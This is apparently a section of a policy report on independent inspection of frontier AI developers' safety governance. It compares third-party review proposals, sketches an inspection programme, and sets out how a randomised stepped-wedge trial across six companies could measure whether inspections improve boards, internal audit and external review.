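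Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine a voluntary alternative in which a developer hires an outsider to check whether it follows its own safety framework. They describe three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a large accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the developer announces only that a review took place. At the highest, technical experts join the accountants, the reviewers also use logs and interviews, and the developer delays certain releases until it has corrected failures in key areas.

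Homewood and colleagues also show how to make a vague promise checkable. For example, a company might promise to keep its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. It could back this up with specific controls, such as naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer would then test a random selection of these controls. A government inspector could use the same method.

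A reviewer who wants to keep a client may approve a company that has broken its promises. Homewood and colleagues suggest choosing a reviewer that sells the company nothing else, and note that well-known firms have reputations to protect. The auditors in Gujarat reported falsely even though they risked losing their certification, so those safeguards are probably too weak unless someone re-checks the work.

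Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private certifiers. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, rejects any such protection. Under its plan, federal examiners would inspect every large developer from the start, and accredited private firms would join them only if enough qualified firms existed. Eventually, each developer might choose one private examiner for each type of risk while the government assigned another. Officials would investigate if the two reached markedly different conclusions, which would be a fairly cheap way to catch a lenient examiner.

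ARI would never let private firms decide whether a developer's framework meets federal standards. That seems right, because private examiners can check whether a developer kept its commitments, but someone accountable to the public should decide whether those commitments were strict enough.

### Staff, secrets, cost and speed

All of these proposals need people who understand both frontier AI and how large companies make decisions. Wills hopes the chance to exercise real authority in the public interest will attract some of them despite lower pay. Homewood and colleagues would combine accountants with a specialist evaluation firm. ARI expects that the government could maintain deep expertise but probably couldn't employ enough staff to examine every developer and risk continuously.

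Each additional person who sees a developer's secrets could leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In their account of a breach at the bank Capital One, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfigured system during a compliance review and later exploited it to reach customers' data. Homewood and colleagues recommend recording every file a reviewer opens and dividing the work so that no reviewer sees everything.

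These precautions don't stop employees from withholding information, which they may do because they fear retaliation or believe that speaking up will change nothing. Private interviews would make it easier for employees to talk, though managers at a small company may still guess who said what.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company reduce the cost by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and carrying out its own review before they arrive. This is also the option most likely to strengthen internal oversight, provided internal audit does the first review. ARI would collect private examiners' fees through a regulator-run fund, much like the central pool in the Gujarat experiment.

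Development may still move faster than any schedule. Homewood and colleagues recommend a yearly review even at their highest level of ambition, but acknowledge this may be too slow. Regular dates can also lead to what they call "review-time behavior", in which staff follow the rules only around the visit. If reviews were tied to major releases, staff would take that extra care when it is most useful, but companies would have a reason to resist any review that might delay a launch. ARI would require developers to report every quarter, and within four business days of a major change, on how far AI has automated their research. Inspectors could use these reports to decide when to come early, if companies filed them honestly.

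### A model programme

An authority could combine the more practical parts of these proposals in a programme with four elements.

| Element | When | What inspectors do | What the company can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core inspection | Once a year | Follow several release decisions from the first test to the board, and examine internal audit's work | The month, but not which decisions |
| Random check | At 48 hours' notice | Examine one training run or release that they have drawn by lot | Only that every run and release has the same chance |
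| Follow-up visit | After the next release, or within six months | Test whether corrections work in practice | That it will happen, but not which corrections inspectors will test |
| Report to the board | Within a month of each core inspection | Present the findings to the directors in person, with part of the meeting closed to management | The date |

Suppose a developer has 12 major releases and large training runs a year, and each has a one-in-three chance of being checked. The developer would receive four checks a year on average, with less than a 1% chance of receiving none. The odds would stay the same after every check, so staff would have no reason to relax afterwards. Inspectors would select the releases and runs to check from the developer's computing and deployment logs.

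It is unclear whether inspecting AI developers at short notice would uncover more problems. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* reports that a Danish study found unannounced hospital surveys no better than announced ones at detecting problems. Australia nevertheless made short-notice assessment compulsory for its hospitals after a trial that began in 2017.

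The programme would not need a large staff. If a core inspection took six people three weeks, each of four random checks took three people one week, and the follow-up and reports took one person ten weeks, each developer would require 40 person-weeks a year. Six full-time inspectors could then cover six developers, assuming each inspector worked 40 weeks a year. Giving each of those developers a permanent team as large as those the Federal Reserve had in 2014 would take 90 to 120 people. These figures are illustrative, and a single serious finding could easily double the work, but they suggest that skilled inspectors would be harder to find than the money to pay them.

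### An experiment with six companies

The authority could learn whether the programme works by using a lottery to decide which developers to inspect first. Suppose it draws three of six for the first year. After 12 months, researchers compare how much oversight has improved at those three developers and at the three still waiting.

There are only 20 ways to choose three companies from six. If inspection had no effect on any company, each company's result would have been the same in either group, so researchers can calculate the difference between the groups under all 20 draws. The p-value is the share of draws that would give a difference at least as large as the real one. It can't be lower than 1 in 20, or 0.05, and it reaches that only if every inspected company improves more than every waiting company.

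For example, the three inspected companies might gain 20, 15 and 12 points on a 100-point scale, while the three still waiting for inspection gain 8, 5 and 3. The p-value would then be 0.05, which is the usual threshold. If the waiting company that gained 8 points had gained 14 instead, the p-value would be 0.10. These p-values come from one-sided tests, which test only for improvement. A two-sided test, which also tests for harm, could not give a p-value below 0.10 with so few companies.

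Such an experiment would miss many real effects because companies' scores will change by different amounts even without inspections. If inspection raised a company's score by one standard deviation of that ordinary variation, the three inspected companies would all finish ahead of the others about 26% of the time, assuming the changes follow a normal distribution. If the effect were twice as large, they would do so about 62% of the time.

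The authority could instead inspect one company at a time, in random order. *Effects of external inspections on sepsis detection and treatment* (2020), by Husabø, Nilsen and colleagues, used this stepped-wedge design in Norwegian hospitals. Six companies can be inspected in 720 orders, so the smallest possible p-value falls to 1 in 720, or about 0.0014. The p-value would be that low only if the improvements matched the actual order of inspections better than any other order.

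The lower minimum p-value is useful because researchers will want to study several outcomes. If they measure the board, internal audit and external review at three dates each, they will make nine comparisons, any of which could mislead them by chance. A common correction would require a p-value below about 0.0056 for each comparison, which researchers can reach with 720 possible orders but not with 20 possible draws. The random order also lets them compare each company with its own past and with companies still waiting to be inspected at the same date.

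Although there are 720 possible orders, the sample is still only six companies, so one unusual company can distort the estimate. If the experiment stopped after four visits, orders that differed only in who came fifth and sixth would be indistinguishable. The p-value is also valid only if the authority keeps to the order it drew by lottery and doesn't, for example, move a company to the front after an incident.

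Estimating how much inspection helps requires stronger assumptions. Researchers would have to assume that the companies would otherwise have followed similar trends, that the effect appears within a predictable time, and that inspecting one company doesn't change the others. The last assumption is doubtful because developers watch one another closely and hire one another's staff. If companies still awaiting inspection learned from those already inspected, the experiment would underestimate the effect.

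An AI authority could have someone outside the inspectorate draw the order of inspections at random before the trial begins. In *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions*, a planned trial of brain-injury screening, a statistician uses a computer to do this for the hospitals. Researchers can also stagger a programme without a lottery. *Pharmacist-Driven Transitions of Care Practice Model for Prescribing Oral Antimicrobials*, a study at five Michigan hospitals, does so and relies on the staggered timing to control for general trends. A regulator might prefer to start with the developer that worries it most, but with six very different companies, a deliberate order would make it hard to separate the effect of inspection from whatever had caused the concern.

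### Why lasting change needs its own lottery

A stepped-wedge experiment gradually runs out of uninspected companies to use for comparison. Suppose the authority visits one developer every six months, and researchers measure any company due for a visit just before it takes place. The table shows how many companies would still be waiting for a visit when researchers measured each inspected company.

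| Order of visit | Waiting companies after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sixth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 24 months, only the first two companies have another company to be compared with. Longer gaps between visits would help, but the experiment is already slow. If it started in January 2027, the sixth visit would be in July 2029 and the last measurement in July 2031. At the release rate that Gomez and colleagues cite, each developer would have released about 15 major models by then.

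The programme's return visits also make its lasting effect hard to measure. If a company's board is still asking good questions after two years of inspections, researchers can't tell whether it would have kept doing so without the return visits.

The authority could test this with a second lottery among the findings that companies have corrected. Inspectors would revisit half of the corrections as usual and leave the other half alone until month 24, except where a failure could be dangerous. Suppose 24 of the 30 corrections that inspectors revisited still work, compared with 15 of the 30 they left alone. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. The result would suggest that half of the corrections last without return visits and that the visits preserve many of the others. It would not show whether the board had changed permanently, because each company has only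 one board and researchers can't divide it between the two groups.

### Randomising releases and teams

Researchers could get more data by comparing teams within each company. Because the checks are already chosen at random, researchers could compare the next release or training run by teams that had a check with the next one by teams that didn't. If six developers each had 12 releases and training runs a year, there would be 72 cases, about 24 of them with a check.

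Medical researchers have used stepped-wedge designs on this scale. *Researching effective approaches to cleaning in hospitals* covered 11 Australian hospitals, and its planners noted that hospitals might not have joined if some would never get the new cleaning methods. *A randomised controlled trial investigating the effect of improving the cleaning* took place in one hospital, where ten wards started the improved cleaning in pairs, one pair every six weeks.

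Teams at an AI developer influence one another more than separate companies do. Engineers talk, and the same internal auditors may review every team's work. If a check raised one team's score by 20 points and an unchecked team's score rose by 15 after it heard about the check, comparing the two would show an effect of only 5 points. The comparison could also overstate the effect if the company moved its best risk staff to the checked teams, so that those teams improved while the others got worse.

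Comparisons between teams are best for learning whether checks change everyday work, for example whether staff retest a model after altering it. Evidence on boards would have to come from comparisons between companies. Researchers should report the two separately, because a clear result from 72 cases could otherwise hide the lack of evidence about six boards.

### What to measure, and who should score it

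Researchers would score each part of a company's internal oversight from 0 to 100 before its first inspection and again 6, 12 and 24 months after it. They would score companies still waiting for inspection on the same dates. Indicators such as overdue corrections and refused access could supplement these scores, but a judgement about real decisions should count the most.

| Part of internal oversight | What scorers read | What would earn a high score |
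|---|---|---|
| Board | Papers, minutes and later correspondence for the three hardest release decisions since the last measurement | Directors saw the test results, questioned a doubtful one and made sure that somebody acted |
| Internal audit | The audit plan, and the evidence behind a random sample of corrections the auditors accepted | Auditors chose difficult subjects and tested the corrections themselves |
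| External review | The contract, requests for access, drafts and the company's response | The reviewer saw what it needed, published without interference and got an answer to each recommendation |

Six months after its inspection, a company would typically have released one or two major models, so a good score might show only that it had made the correction once. It would have released about three by 12 months and six or seven by 24 months. Some of the people who met the inspectors would probably have left by 24 months, so a score at that point would better test whether the company had made the change routine.

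*The influence of hospital accreditation* is a precedent for following an organisation before and after a visit. The study surveyed staff at a Hong Kong hospital about its culture 9 months before an accreditation assessment, then 3 and 15 months after the hospital was accredited. It covered only one hospital, so it could not compare the changes there with those at a hospital without accreditation.

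Inspectors should not score the results of their own visits. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* reports that the regional inspection teams in the Norwegian study collected the data from patient records. But judging whether a director asked a searching question is much more subjective than recording when a patient received antibiotics, and inspectors who had spent three weeks with a company would naturally hope to see an improvement.

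The scorers should therefore not know which companies had been inspected. Someone else would remove names, dates and references to inspectors from the documents, then mix the files from different companies and years. Two people would score each file independently. Because the six companies are well known, some scorers will recognise a model or an argument anyway. Researchers could ask scorers to guess whether each file came from before or after an inspection, and trust the scores less if the guesses were right much more often than chance.

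The researchers should also publish their plan before the first visit, naming one main outcome, such as the internal audit score after 12 months. Otherwise, researchers who measured nine outcomes could emphasise whichever one happened to improve. *Effects of external inspection on sepsis detection and treatment* (Hovlid, Frich and colleagues, 2017) set out the plan for the Norwegian study three years before the results appeared.

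### What could confound the result

Over several years, AI developers will change for reasons other than inspections, and some events will affect all of them at once. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June 2026, one day after a White House executive order on AI and alongside a draft bill from two members of Congress. A simple comparison of a developer before and after an inspection that month could credit the inspectors with changes that the politicians had prompted.

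Companies still waiting for inspection help researchers separate its effect from that of outside events, because they experience the same events as inspected companies. But an event that changes every company can also leave inspectors less to improve. If all the signatories of the White House Accord set up checking teams by its deadlines, later inspections can't cause them to do so. The annual audits in Illinois start in January 2028, partway through a trial with visits from January 2027 to July 2029. From then on, researchers would be testing what inspection adds to an audit, so they should report the results before and after that date separately.

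Incidents are harder to deal with because they may affect only one company, and outsiders may not hear of them. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If a board became stricter after an undisclosed incident, researchers who knew only about the inspection would attribute the change to the inspection. They would need confidential access to every company's incident log, including those of companies not yet inspected. Even then, with companies inspected one at a time, one badly timed incident could ruin a comparison.

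Companies may also start improving before their inspection. The Hong Kong hospital looked for gaps and began fixing them before its assessment, so a first survey taken a week before the assessors arrived would have missed much of the change. Such preparation is one of the benefits of having inspections, but it makes the effect of the visit look smaller. A company that knew it would be last might also postpone reforms it had already planned, which would make inspection look more effective than it is. An AI authority should therefore take its first measurements before it draws the inspection order, and tell each company its date only a few weeks ahead.

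If the head of internal audit leaves after nine months, researchers should keep scoring the audit function and record the departure, because a change that depends on one person is less likely to last. They should also score whether staff made the right checks for the model in question, since a test that suited last year's model may be useless for this year's. If two developers merged before the trial began, the number of possible inspection orders would fall from 720 to 120. If two of the five remaining companies were inspected first, there would be only ten ways to choose them, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.10.

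### What would count against inspection

An experiment this small would miss many real effects, so a p-value above 0.05 would not show that inspection had failed. The authority would have to decide in advance on the smallest improvement that would justify the visits, perhaps 5 points on the 100-point scale. If the estimate was close to zero and its margin of error excluded a gain of 5 points, that would be good evidence against the claim that inspection improves internal oversight. With six companies, the margin will probably be too wide to exclude such a gain, so the authority might have to combine results from several countries or rounds of inspection.

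Two patterns should worry the authority even without a precise estimate of the effect of inspection. Inspected companies might set up more committees and write more policies while their scores on real decisions stayed the same. Scores might also rise after six months but return to their old level by 24 months wherever inspectors had not come back. In the second case, inspection would still have an effect, but the authority would have to keep funding repeat visits and could not claim that companies had learned to oversee themselves.

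The worst result would be for inspections to weaken internal oversight. Internal auditors might record fewer serious problems after an inspection because managers feared what the next inspectors would read, or employees might stop confiding in outside reviewers. A fall in recorded problems could also mean that the company had become safer, so the scorers would need to check whether auditors had missed problems that were visible in the logs. If the auditors had missed more problems than before the inspection, and auditors at companies still awaiting inspection had not, the authority should stop and redesign the programme before inspecting the remaining companies.

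The program in ARI's blueprint would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with reviews of its effectiveness in the later years. But officials would examine every covered developer from the outset, so those reviews would have no uninspected companies for comparison. Congress could fix this by requiring a random order for the first core inspections, while letting officials respond immediately to an emergency at any company.
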